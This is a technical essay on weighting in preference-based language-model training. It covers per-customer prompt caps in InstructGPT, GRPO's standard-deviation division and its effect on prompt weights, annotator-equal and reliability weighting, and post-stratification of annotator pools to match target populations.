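Ties may have made the weights less equal than the formula suggests. The labeling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the team dropped tied pairs from training. The published formula divides by the number of possible pairs, including ties. If the code did the same, a list of four responses with three tied pairs had half the weight of a list with no ties.

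### A cap on each customer's prompts

Even when all prompts have equal weight, a customer who submits many prompts has more influence over what the model learns to answer. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. The team removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, though an appendix lists the limit as roughly 200 per organization. A customer with 2,000 prompts therefore counted ten times as much as one with 20, not a hundred times. Below the limit, customers still counted in proportion to how many prompts they submitted.

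Survey statisticians do something similar when they trim weights, capping the largest ones and accepting some bias so that a few respondents don't make the estimate too noisy. The OpenAI cap instead limits a customer's total weight by discarding prompts.

The 200-prompt cap can't have affected many customers. The reward model's training set had 26,584 customer prompts, an average of 5.35 per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. At most about 110 of them could have reached the cap, and each would have supplied only 0.6 percent of the full training set. The validation prompts came from other customers, who averaged 28 each, so heavier users had more influence on tests of the reward model than on its training.

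### Right-or-wrong rewards

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and Liu and colleagues called the effect of this a "question-level difficulty bias". Dr. GRPO leaves out both this division and the division by length.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact effect on a single group. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses, and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones. Without the division, a correct response has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and an incorrect one $-k/G$, so the group's update is

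$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar s_+ \;-\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_- \;=\; \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Dividing the advantages by $\sigma$ leaves $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The share of correct responses is $p = k/G$, so the prompt's weight is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. For groups of 16, the weights are as follows.

| Correct responses out of 16 | With division | Without division |
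|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When GRPO samples 16 responses per prompt, a prompt with 8 correct responses counts about 2.1 times as much as a prompt with 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, it would count about 4.3 times as much.

The bias toward very easy and very hard prompts is relative to the column without division, since evenly split prompts have the most weight in both columns. The weights without division are the ones a developer gets by maximizing the plain average of all prompts' success rates. They are small for very easy and very hard prompts because a success rate near 0 or 1 changes slowly as the model's parameters change. In the simplest case, where one parameter sets the log-odds of success, the gradient of the success rate is exactly $p(1-p)$.

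In large groups, keeping the division amounts to maximizing the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. Raising a hard prompt's success rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.19 to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, almost twice the 0.10 added by raising an easier prompt's rate from 50 to 55 percent.

To measure the effect on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups of responses per prompt, problems with a solve rate below 10 or above 90 percent would receive 24.7 percent of the gradient with the division and 13.9 percent without it. In a simulation with 8 responses per prompt, the shares were much closer, at 17.0 and 14.3 percent. The simulation gave each of 6,000 artificial prompts one parameter of its own, so it checks the formulas but doesn't show how a language model would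 respond.

Tests on language models give mixed results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school math for 80 steps. Two runs without either of GRPO's divisions reached accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for a standard run. This difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

But *GDPO* (2026) tested small models on calling software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. When the division by the standard deviation was removed, average accuracy fell from 30.2 to 29.3 percent, and the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76 percent to zero. This may be because responses differing only in format had similar total rewards, so their groups had little weight without the division.

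### Unanimous groups

When the responses in a group are all correct or all incorrect, the reward gives no gradient under either rule. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is unanimous in this way with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a prompt with a 5 percent success rate and 8 responses, that is 66 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate that across Big-Math, 44 percent of groups of 8 would be unanimous, and 17 percent of groups of 64.

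*DAPO* filters out these groups and samples more prompts to keep the number of useful ones constant. The discarded groups had zero gradient, so replacing them with other randomly drawn prompts raises every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor and doesn't shift weight between prompts.

Redrawing responses to a prompt until their rewards differ would shift weight toward prompts that rarely produce a mixed group. The DAPO version in Bay and Yearick's simulation seems to work this way. It needed 3.5 times as many samples, the extra samples were concentrated on the easiest and hardest prompts, and it improved the hardest quarter of prompts fastest.

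Even when a very hard prompt produces a mixed group, its correct answer gets too little credit. Suppose the model solves a prompt 1 percent of the time, and one of 16 responses is correct. That response's standardized advantage is 3.9, but would be 9.9 if calculated from the true success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that correct answers to such prompts receive too small an advantage in the groups that survive filtering, even after dividing by the standard deviation. A prompt that the model never solves has no weight.

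### Do contested prompts gain weight?

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group containing both right and wrong responses shows that the model's attempts differed, not that people disagreed. A learned reward draws on people's judgments, but it also makes the spread of rewards depend on how far apart the reward model scores the responses.

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are brief and half are detailed, and the reward model scores one kind higher by $d$. The advantages are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, and the standard deviation is also $d/2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1, however small $d$ is.

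Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap reflects how much annotators agree. If 88 percent of them prefer the same kind of answer, the gap is 2, and if 52.5 percent do, it is 0.1. The division gives these two prompts equal weight, whereas without it the prompt with more agreement would have 20 times the weight of the other.

By this reasoning, GRPO's division gives contested prompts more weight, but this doesn't benefit the minority. Training pushes the model toward the answer that 52.5 percent preferred as strongly as it would if 88 percent had preferred it.

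This inference from the formulas assumes that the reward model reproduces the annotators' vote shares. A small gap may mean that people disagree, but it may also mean that everyone finds the two answers almost equally good, or that the reward model has learned little about such prompts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that the division doesn't account for how reliable the scores are.

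The existing measurements concern noise rather than disagreement. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error. When responses are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread in their scores is error, and the division magnifies it. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Bradley-Terry reward model, dropping the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and the creative writing score on another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. On math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this explanation by proving that the minimum noise in a prompt's standardized gradient grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks.

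None of these experiments recorded whether annotators disagreed about the prompts that gained weight. A direct test would need several annotators for each prompt and a record of each prompt's share of the gradient.

A related experiment did use questions that divide people, but its results depend on a different part of GRPO. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match the distribution of human answers to opinion survey questions. A response earned more reward if more people had given that answer, and less if it repeated another response in its group. With two responses per question, GRPO settled on the majority answer, and the squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

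The penalty for repetition had no effect because two matching responses receive the same penalty, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A corrected method that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08. Gao and colleagues had left out the division by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused the collapse. Giving some questions more weight wouldn't have prevented the collapse, since the update on each question already pointed toward the majority answer.

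### When annotators write their own prompts

Customers wrote 80 percent of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model and all the prompts for reinforcement learning, while about 40 labelers judged the answers. The labelers also wrote the other 20 percent of the reward model's prompts, or about 165 each if they shared the work evenly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers may have misjudged what the customers wanted. But separating prompt writing from judging lets a developer change how much each labeler counts without changing how much each topic counts, as long as all labelers see a similar mix of prompts.

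This isn't possible when people judge only answers to their own prompts. Suppose Ana writes eight prompts about travel and Ben writes two about abortion. With equal weight on each prompt, abortion has 20 percent of the total. With equal weight on each person, it has 50 percent. Had both of them judged all ten prompts, giving Ben more weight would have left the topics' shares unchanged. In general, if person $j$ has weight $v_j$ and devotes a share $q_{jt}$ of their prompts to topic $t$, that topic's weight is

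$$W_t = \sum_j v_j\,q_{jt}.$$

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to write prompts and rate the responses of 21 language models. They asked each participant to have six conversations with the models: two on any topic, two on something important to the participant and two on something controversial.

Participants' identities partly predicted what they asked about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, so giving older participants more weight would also give those topics more weight. Participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. But only 11 percent of the estimated relationships between identity and topic were statistically significant, and most clusters of similar prompts came from a diverse mix of people.

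The overlap makes it harder to tell what a group prefers. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more often about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might do badly. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4 when the real cause was the topic. To rank models, they used a subset of 1,246 participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, though this doesn't balance the topics within each type. They also compared people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the topic was the same, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain all of the differences.

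Giving each person equal total weight doesn't give them equal influence on each topic. Someone who spends three of six conversations on abortion counts three times as much on that subject as someone who spends one of six. This suits a developer who wants to serve the people who ask about a subject, but not one who wants the answers to reflect everyone's views.

Longer conversations also gain weight, and InstructGPT's correction would widen the gap. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt and two at each later turn, and a conversation could last 2 to 10 turns. With four opening responses, a two-turn conversation gives 7 comparisons and a ten-turn conversation gives 15, so the longer one counts about twice as much if every comparison has equal weight. InstructGPT's correction would divide by the number of pairs at each turn, giving every turn equal weight, and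 the longer conversation would then count five times as much.

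## How prolific annotators come to count for more

Some preference datasets depend heavily on a few people, and Anthropic's early data are an extreme case. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly 20 of them supplied about 80 percent of the data. Every comparison had equal weight, so those 20 also had about 80 percent of the weight in the loss.

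### How unequal the contributions are

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare Anthropic's dataset with PRISM and with Community Alignment, a dataset they collected at Meta from people in five countries. The means in the table come from dividing their totals.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Mean per annotator | Median per annotator | Identifies annotators |
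|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | Unknown | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 67 | Yes |

A small group of annotators probably doesn't dominate either PRISM or Community Alignment, because the mean number of conversations per annotator is slightly below the median in both. When a few people do most of the work, the mean is usually far above the median. PRISM's organizers asked everyone for six conversations, which kept the counts similar. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations.

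If the 80 percent figure holds for Anthropic's whole release, the 20 most prolific people gave about 6,800 comparisons each and the other 95 gave about 350 each. Outside researchers can't check these counts or reweight the data by person, because the release doesn't link comparisons to annotators. They can count and reweight judgments by person in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four judgments per comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref's annotator identities to group comparisons by person.

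### Four ways to weight annotators

Let $N_j$ be the number of comparisons from annotator $j$, and $\bar\ell_j$ the average loss on them. If all of a person's comparisons have the same weight $w_j$, the reduced loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_j N_j w_j\,\bar\ell_j}{\sum_j N_j w_j}.$$

If annotator $j$ contributes $N_j$ comparisons, each with weight $w_j$, that annotator's total weight is $N_j w_j$. Weighting all comparisons equally makes this total proportional to $N_j$, while weighting all annotators equally makes it the same for everyone. A cap or a partial correction falls in between.

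| Scheme | Weight of one comparison | Annotator's total weight | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-equal | $1$ | $N_j$ | The average over comparisons |
| Partial correction, $0<\alpha<1$ | $N_j^{-\alpha}$ | $N_j^{1-\alpha}$ | The average over annotators drawn with probability proportional to $N_j^{1-\alpha}$ |
| Cap at $C$ comparisons | $\min(1,\, C/N_j)$ | $\min(N_j,\, C)$ | The average over comparisons if nobody counted for more than $C$ |
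| Annotator-equal | $1/N_j$ | $1$ | The average over annotators |

The next table applies these schemes to the approximate Anthropic counts, with 20 people making 6,800 comparisons each and 95 making 350 each. The last column is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision if differences between people were the only source of noise.

| Scheme | Share of the 20 prolific annotators | Weight of one prolific annotator relative to one other | Effective number of annotators |
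|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-equal | 80% | 19.4 | 31 |
| Partial correction, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 48% | 4.4 | 69 |
| Cap at 1,000 | 38% | 2.9 | 90 |
| Annotator-equal | 17% | 1 | 115 |

If the prolific annotators chose long responses 10 percentage points more often than the others, weighting comparisons equally would make the overall rate of choosing long responses 6.3 points higher than weighting annotators equally would.

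A partial correction is hard to justify as an estimand, because few people would want to know the average over annotators drawn in proportion to the square root of their output. It is a compromise that requires the developer to pick $\alpha$. A cap is easier to explain to the people it affects.

A developer can enforce a cap by weighting each of a prolific annotator's comparisons by $C/N_j$, which uses all of them. Keeping a random $C$ of them instead gives the same loss on average but discards the other judgments. Stopping annotators after their first $C$ comparisons frees money to hire new ones, but then nobody in the data has much experience.

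Giving each person equal weight loses little precision when everyone has labeled many comparisons. The most precise weights, from the section on survey statistics, are proportional to $N_j/(1+(N_j-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With $\rho = 0.1$, someone with 6,800 comparisons gets a weight of 9.99, and someone with 350 gets almost the same, 9.75.

Someone who gave a single comparison would get a weight of 1, about a tenth as much. There may be many such people even though the average is 350, and annotator-equal weighting would make each of their comparisons count as much as thousands of someone else's. The most precise weight rises quickly over the first few comparisons and then levels off at $1/\rho$, which limits how much any one annotator can count.

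### Do prolific annotators judge differently?

The four schemes have the same target if the amount people label is unrelated to how they judge. This may not hold for Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues chose which of the most prolific workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and continued to work with this group throughout the project. The selected workers therefore differed from the others at least in how they wrote, and their continued work added to their weight.

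Speed also contributed. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, produced data much faster than workers on the freelancing site Upwork and accounted for about 80 percent of the datasets. Payment per task rewards people who work quickly, while Upwork makes it easy for developers to pay by the hour instead.

Even among equally fast workers, the more decisive ones counted for more. Workers rated how strongly they preferred one response over the other, and the team left out comparisons with the weakest rating. Someone who often found the two responses nearly equal therefore had fewer comparisons included than someone who always had a clear favorite.

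Bai and colleagues also suspected, without measuring it, that people who had done the task many times drifted toward "more esoteric interactions" because the team discouraged repetition. If they were right, prolific annotators changed the mix of topics even if their taste in responses was typical.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether response time indicates how strong a preference is. They ranked each annotator's comparisons separately by response time, because some people are always faster than others, and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to the quicker choices. This didn't help on MultiPref, possibly because annotators also spent time entering ratings and justifications. The result gives no reason to trust quick choices more than slow ones, but the experiment didn't test whether fast workers prefer different responses.

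The first section cited *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) as a case where weights barely mattered. In it, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 such cases and sorted them by likely cause. The largest category was "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real opinion. Within each category, giving annotators rather than cases equal weight changed the average gap between scores by less than one point.

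Across all 44 cases, the difference was larger, at 35.0 points by case and 33.2 by annotator. This can happen if people with several cases have more of them in the categories with the biggest gaps.

These averages measure how far apart a person's inconsistent scores are, not which responses people prefer, and they exclude everyone whose repeated scores were close together. PRISM is also poorly suited to detecting an effect of volume, since its design kept people's contributions similar in number. The result therefore doesn't show that reweighting annotators would leave a reward model unchanged.

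The paper also reports that 19.9 percent of the matched PRISM pairs were inconsistent, but that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their own pairs. These figures probably describe different sets of pairs. If they described the same set, people with many pairs would have to be far more consistent than people with few. The first figure covers 683 pairs, while an appendix counts 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, with 54.9 percent inconsistent. That is close to the median annotator's rate, so these data give little sign that inconsistency is related to how many pairs an annotator has. The larger set may also include scores for different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently.

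Community Alignment would allow a more direct test. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could check whether annotators who labeled more chose differently from others who saw the same responses. Anthropic's data and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so they don't allow this comparison.

Even this test could miss real differences if the responses were too similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country when the responses expressed different values. Language models rarely produced such varied responses. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four sampled responses contained one that favored traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses together, with diverse values, raised this to 60 percent. Without that variety, prolific and occasional annotators could make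 the same choices because the response one group wanted wasn't there.

### The case for weighting by reliability

Annotator-equal weighting gives careless annotators the same influence as careful ones. Annotators who click at random split their votes about evenly between the two responses, which makes a real preference look weaker. Suppose 80 percent of careful annotators prefer one response, but 30 percent of all annotators click at random. That response then gets 71 percent of the votes, and its Bradley-Terry score advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

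Some inconsistency is hard to explain as anything but noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the same accurate explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15. One remedy they suggest is to multiply each annotator's loss $L_j$ by a reliability score $R_j$:

$$L = \sum_j R_j\,L_j.$$

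The effect of the reliability score depends on whether $L_j$ is a sum or a mean. If $L_j$ is a sum over the annotator's comparisons, their total weight is $R_j N_j$, so halving their reliability score halves their weight. But in the Anthropic example, a prolific annotator starts with 19 times the weight of another, and halving their score would still leave them with 9.5 times the weight. If $L_j$ is a mean, annotators have equal weight before the reliability score adjusts it.

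Measuring reliability also takes a lot of data from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators some items twice, well apart, and say that a reliable estimate needs at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, so an annotator would have to judge roughly 190 to 400 items to reach that many repeats. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. At those rates of repetition, a developer could measure reliability only for prolific annotators and would have to assume a score for everyone else.

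### What filtering inconsistent annotators changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. For each annotator, they calculated how much that person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the person's ratings. They counted annotators with a low ratio as consistent.

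According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. The detailed results support a smaller shift in the mean. The 13.19 points are the difference in mean harm rating between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half that, about 6.6 points.

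The 18.6 percent is harder to trace. In a simulation that drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half flipped the majority label on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The figure could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts combined, 28, out of about 150. In the second case, it combines the effects of two opposite filters, and removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11 percent of labels. Removing a random half would probably flip some labels too, so only the flips beyond that number can be attributed to inconsistency.

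The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

### Noise, hard questions and unusual views

The filter would also change whose views the data represent. Annotators with higher inconsistency ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency isn't neutral noise. But removing inconsistent annotators would make the remaining group stricter, and someone who thinks the strict view is wrong could fairly object.

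The measure may contribute to the correlation. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to graphic. An annotator who rates them all 100 has no variation within the theme and counts as perfectly consistent. One who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 looks less consistent, but may have read them more carefully. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to rate a graphic request about animal abuse as more harmful than a milder one, and anyone who does so adds variation within the theme.

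Inconsistency also depended more on the topic than on the person. In a statistical model of the ratios, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variance. Differences between topics accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and stable differences between annotators accounted for about 11 percent. A single reliability score per person would therefore miss most of this variation and could penalize people for having judged difficult topics.

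Some inconsistent answers may be informative. One PRISM participant rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have cared about both qualities. Discarding such judgments would remove people's mixed feelings from the data.

Coyne also applies the distinction between annotators' roles to filtering. Checking for agreement suits annotators who extend the designers' judgment or answer questions of fact, but it defeats the purpose when annotators represent the public, because a varied public should disagree.

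As Coyne notes, OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT counted against candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time, which fit the stated aim of following the researchers' preferences. Bai and colleagues didn't filter by agreement, and their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. The tasks differed, but a similar cutoff might have removed many of the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's data.

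### When the model decides who is reliable

Instead of repeating items, some methods estimate reliability during training from how well each judgment fits the model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the annotator's choice should occur with probability $p$, the method replaces $p$ with

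$$r\,p + (1-r)(1-p).$$

At $r=1$ this is ordinary DPO, at $r=1/2$ the comparison has no effect, and at $r=0$ the method treats the choice as reversed. An older method, Crowd-BT, uses the same formula with one reliability per annotator.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on comparisons from UltraFeedback after randomly reversing 10 to 30 percent of the labels. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 46 to 35 percent as the share of reversed labels grew, while their method's stayed between 53 and 55 percent. Their method lowered the weight of about 30 percent of the reversed labels, but also of 11 to 13 percent of the unreversed ones.

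Random reversals are much easier to handle than disagreement among annotators. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors can mislead the method even when they are a minority. Disagreement can be systematic too, for instance when a group has its own view of religious questions. With a single judgment per comparison, the method can't tell whether a choice that contradicts the model is an error or a different preference.

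Prolific annotators can gain from this. In the first section's example, A picks the brief response 90 times, while B and C pick the long one five times each. With one reliability per annotator, the model can fit the data perfectly by treating A as always right, B and C as always wrong, and the brief response as always better. Reversing all three assumptions fits the data equally well, so the data alone can't determine who is reliable.

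Luo and colleagues resolve this kind of tie by starting from an ordinary DPO fit and adding a penalty for each comparison the method reverses. Reversing the 10 comparisons from B and C adds a smaller penalty than reversing A's 90, so A's preference wins, and the votes of B and C count toward the response they rejected. A penalty for each annotator reversed would favor the long response, because only A would be reversed instead of both B and C.

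Repeating items avoids this problem because it checks annotators against their own earlier answers, so someone with unusual but stable views passes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the test can't detect an annotator who consistently misunderstands the instructions.

Training can also use agreement between annotators without lowering anyone's weight. In another version of their experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons on which MultiPref's four annotators agreed more. The model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on the benchmark RewardBench 2 than with standard Bradley-Terry training. The method needs several judgments per comparison, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether the model serves people in the minority better.

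Developers can also remove noise by dropping prompts instead of annotators. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and only 4 involved contested values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving such generic exchanges out of preference data, which would remove many of the clearest examples of noise.

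## Reweighting an annotator pool to match a population

Annotator-equal weighting gives each annotator the same say, but the annotators may differ from the people the model is meant to serve, because labeling platforms attract some kinds of people more than others. A developer who wants the annotators to represent a wider population must first decide which population that is, then adjust the weights again.

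### Residents, users and requests

The target population could be a country's residents, whether or not they use the model, or the model's users, with each person counted once. It could also be the requests users send, in which case someone who sends 30 a day counts 30 times as much as someone who sends one.

Suppose 40 percent of a country's adults are under 35. Three quarters of these younger adults use the model, compared with half of the older ones, so every 100 adults include 30 younger users and 30 older users. If each younger user sends three requests a day and each older user sends one, the younger group sends 90 requests and the older group sends 30. Younger adults therefore make up 40 percent of the adult population and 50 percent of users, but send 75 percent of requests.

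The usual way to fit a sample to such a target is post-stratification. The analyst sorts annotators into groups called strata, such as age bands, and gives each member of stratum $s$ the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where $P_s$ is the stratum's share of the target population and $S_s$ its share of the annotators. Suppose 60 percent of the annotators are under 35. A concise response appeals to 70 percent of the younger annotators and 30 percent of the older ones, who otherwise prefer a long one.

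| Target | Younger share of target | Weight of a younger annotator | Weight of an older annotator | Share preferring the concise response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted pool) | 60% | 1 | 1 | 54% |
| Residents | 40% | 0.67 | 1.5 | 46% |
| Users | 50% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Requests | 75% | 1.25 | 0.63 | 60% |

Reweighting the pool to match residents or users reduces the weight of younger annotators, while reweighting it to match requests increases their weight. The long response wins among residents, users split evenly between the two responses, and the concise response wins when every request counts equally.

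These weights assume that annotators count equally before reweighting. If older people are 40 percent of the annotators but supply only 20 percent of the comparisons, applying the resident-based weights directly to comparisons gives older people 36 percent of the total weight instead of 60 percent. To correct this, the developer has to either divide each annotator's weight by that person's number of comparisons or calculate $S_s$ as a share of comparisons.

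In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) weighted a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants to represent users rather than all residents. Survey researchers usually weight such samples to match all adults. But AI users are younger and more educated than other adults, so Zou argues that the usual weights would have pulled the sample toward the profile of nonusers. Zou instead multiplied the number of adults in each combination of age and education by the estimated share who use AI, as the example multiplies residents by their rate of use.

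That choice suits a study of users. It works less well for a developer who wants to represent all residents, because giving older users more weight does not directly measure what older non-users want.

OpenAI has published figures on both users and requests. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) counts messages on consumer plans and reports that people under 35 sent the largest share. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts weekly active users and finds that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Weighting by requests would therefore favor both younger users and more experienced ones. The message counts exclude business accounts and the coding product Codex, so a target built from them would leave out much of the use at work.

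Weighting by requests can also concentrate influence in a small group. PRISM's organizers asked the 1,253 participants who had used language models how often they did so, and 110 answered "every day". If each participant were weighted by approximate days of use a month (30 for daily users, 4 for weekly, 2 for more than once a month and 1 for monthly), the 110 daily users would have about 60 percent of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 290. Daily use was rarer in late 2023, when the participants answered, but any target based on requests will depend heavily on the most active users.

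Weighting by requests makes sense for a developer who wants to improve the average answer. A developer who thinks every customer has an equal claim on the product would count each user once. Residents are the better target population for decisions that affect people who never use the model, such as how it should discuss an election.

### What post-stratification assumes

Post-stratification uses the annotators in each stratum to represent the members who did not take part. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, states in its section *3.4.2 Non-probability samples* that for this to work on every question, everyone in a stratum must have the same chance of taking part. For a single question, it is enough that the chance of taking part is unrelated to the answer within each stratum.

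Suppose a fifth of older residents are technology enthusiasts, and 70 percent of these enthusiasts like the concise response. Only 20 percent of the other older residents like it, so 30 percent of all older residents do. If enthusiasts are four times as likely to become annotators, they make up half of the older annotators, and 45 percent of older annotators like the concise response. Weighting the pool to match residents then gives an estimate that 55 percent of residents like the concise response, but the true figure is 46 percent. The unweighted estimate would be 60 percent, so weighting removes only 5 of the 14 points of error.

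Weighting can even increase the error. If only 10 percent of the older annotators liked the concise response, the unweighted pool would give an estimate of 46 percent, which is correct by accident. The pool has too many younger people, but its older members are less likely to prefer concise answers than older people in the population, and the two errors cancel. Weighting corrects the age shares but not the difference in preferences, so the estimate falls to 34 percent.

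Similar failures occur in real surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) concludes that choosing the right variables improves accuracy much more than using complex statistical methods. It also cites two earlier studies of online samples in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes made it worse.

In a well-known success, researchers surveyed Xbox players before the 2012 US presidential election and came closer to the result than an average of ordinary polls. Men were 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of the electorate, so post-stratification by sex alone would have given each woman 15 times the weight of a man. The researchers divided voters into 176,256 groups by party, ideology and previous vote as well as sex, race, age, education and state. Because the groups averaged only about two respondents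 each, they used a statistical model that estimated each group's vote partly from similar groups. *Bit by Bit* warns that elections are an unusually easy case, since pollsters have studied them for almost a century and know which traits predict a vote. Nobody has comparable experience with preferences between chatbot responses.

More strata make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer people in each. When Kirk and colleagues tried to match PRISM's US participants to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, the sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Extra variables also make the weights less equal. When Zou weighted by age and education, the effective sample size was about 1,800 out of 1,999, and adding industry reduced it to about 1,300.

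### Replicating annotations from under-represented groups

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification on training data. Their method, population-aligned instance replication, computes the weights above, rescales them and rounds them to whole numbers. It then includes each annotation in the training data that many times.

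They randomly chose 12 existing annotations for each of 3,000 tweets. Each annotation recorded whether a person found the tweet offensive and whether they considered it hate speech. From these they simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people. If a share $p$ of the original annotators had called a tweet offensive, a type A person called it offensive with probability $p - \beta$ and a type B person with probability $p + \beta$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. They varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four versions of the data.

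| Dataset | Type A annotations per tweet | Type B annotations per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the unbalanced data, type A supplies two thirds of the annotations and type B one third. The population is split evenly between the two types, so the weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which is why each type B annotation appears twice in the adjusted data. The copies add no new opinions, and by Kish's formula the 12 annotations are equivalent to 8 equally weighted ones, slightly fewer than the 9 real ones.

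Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of the original annotators who applied the label. For offensive language, the gap was larger with the unbalanced datasets and grew with $\beta$. With the adjusted data, the gap stayed close to that for the representative data at every $\beta$.

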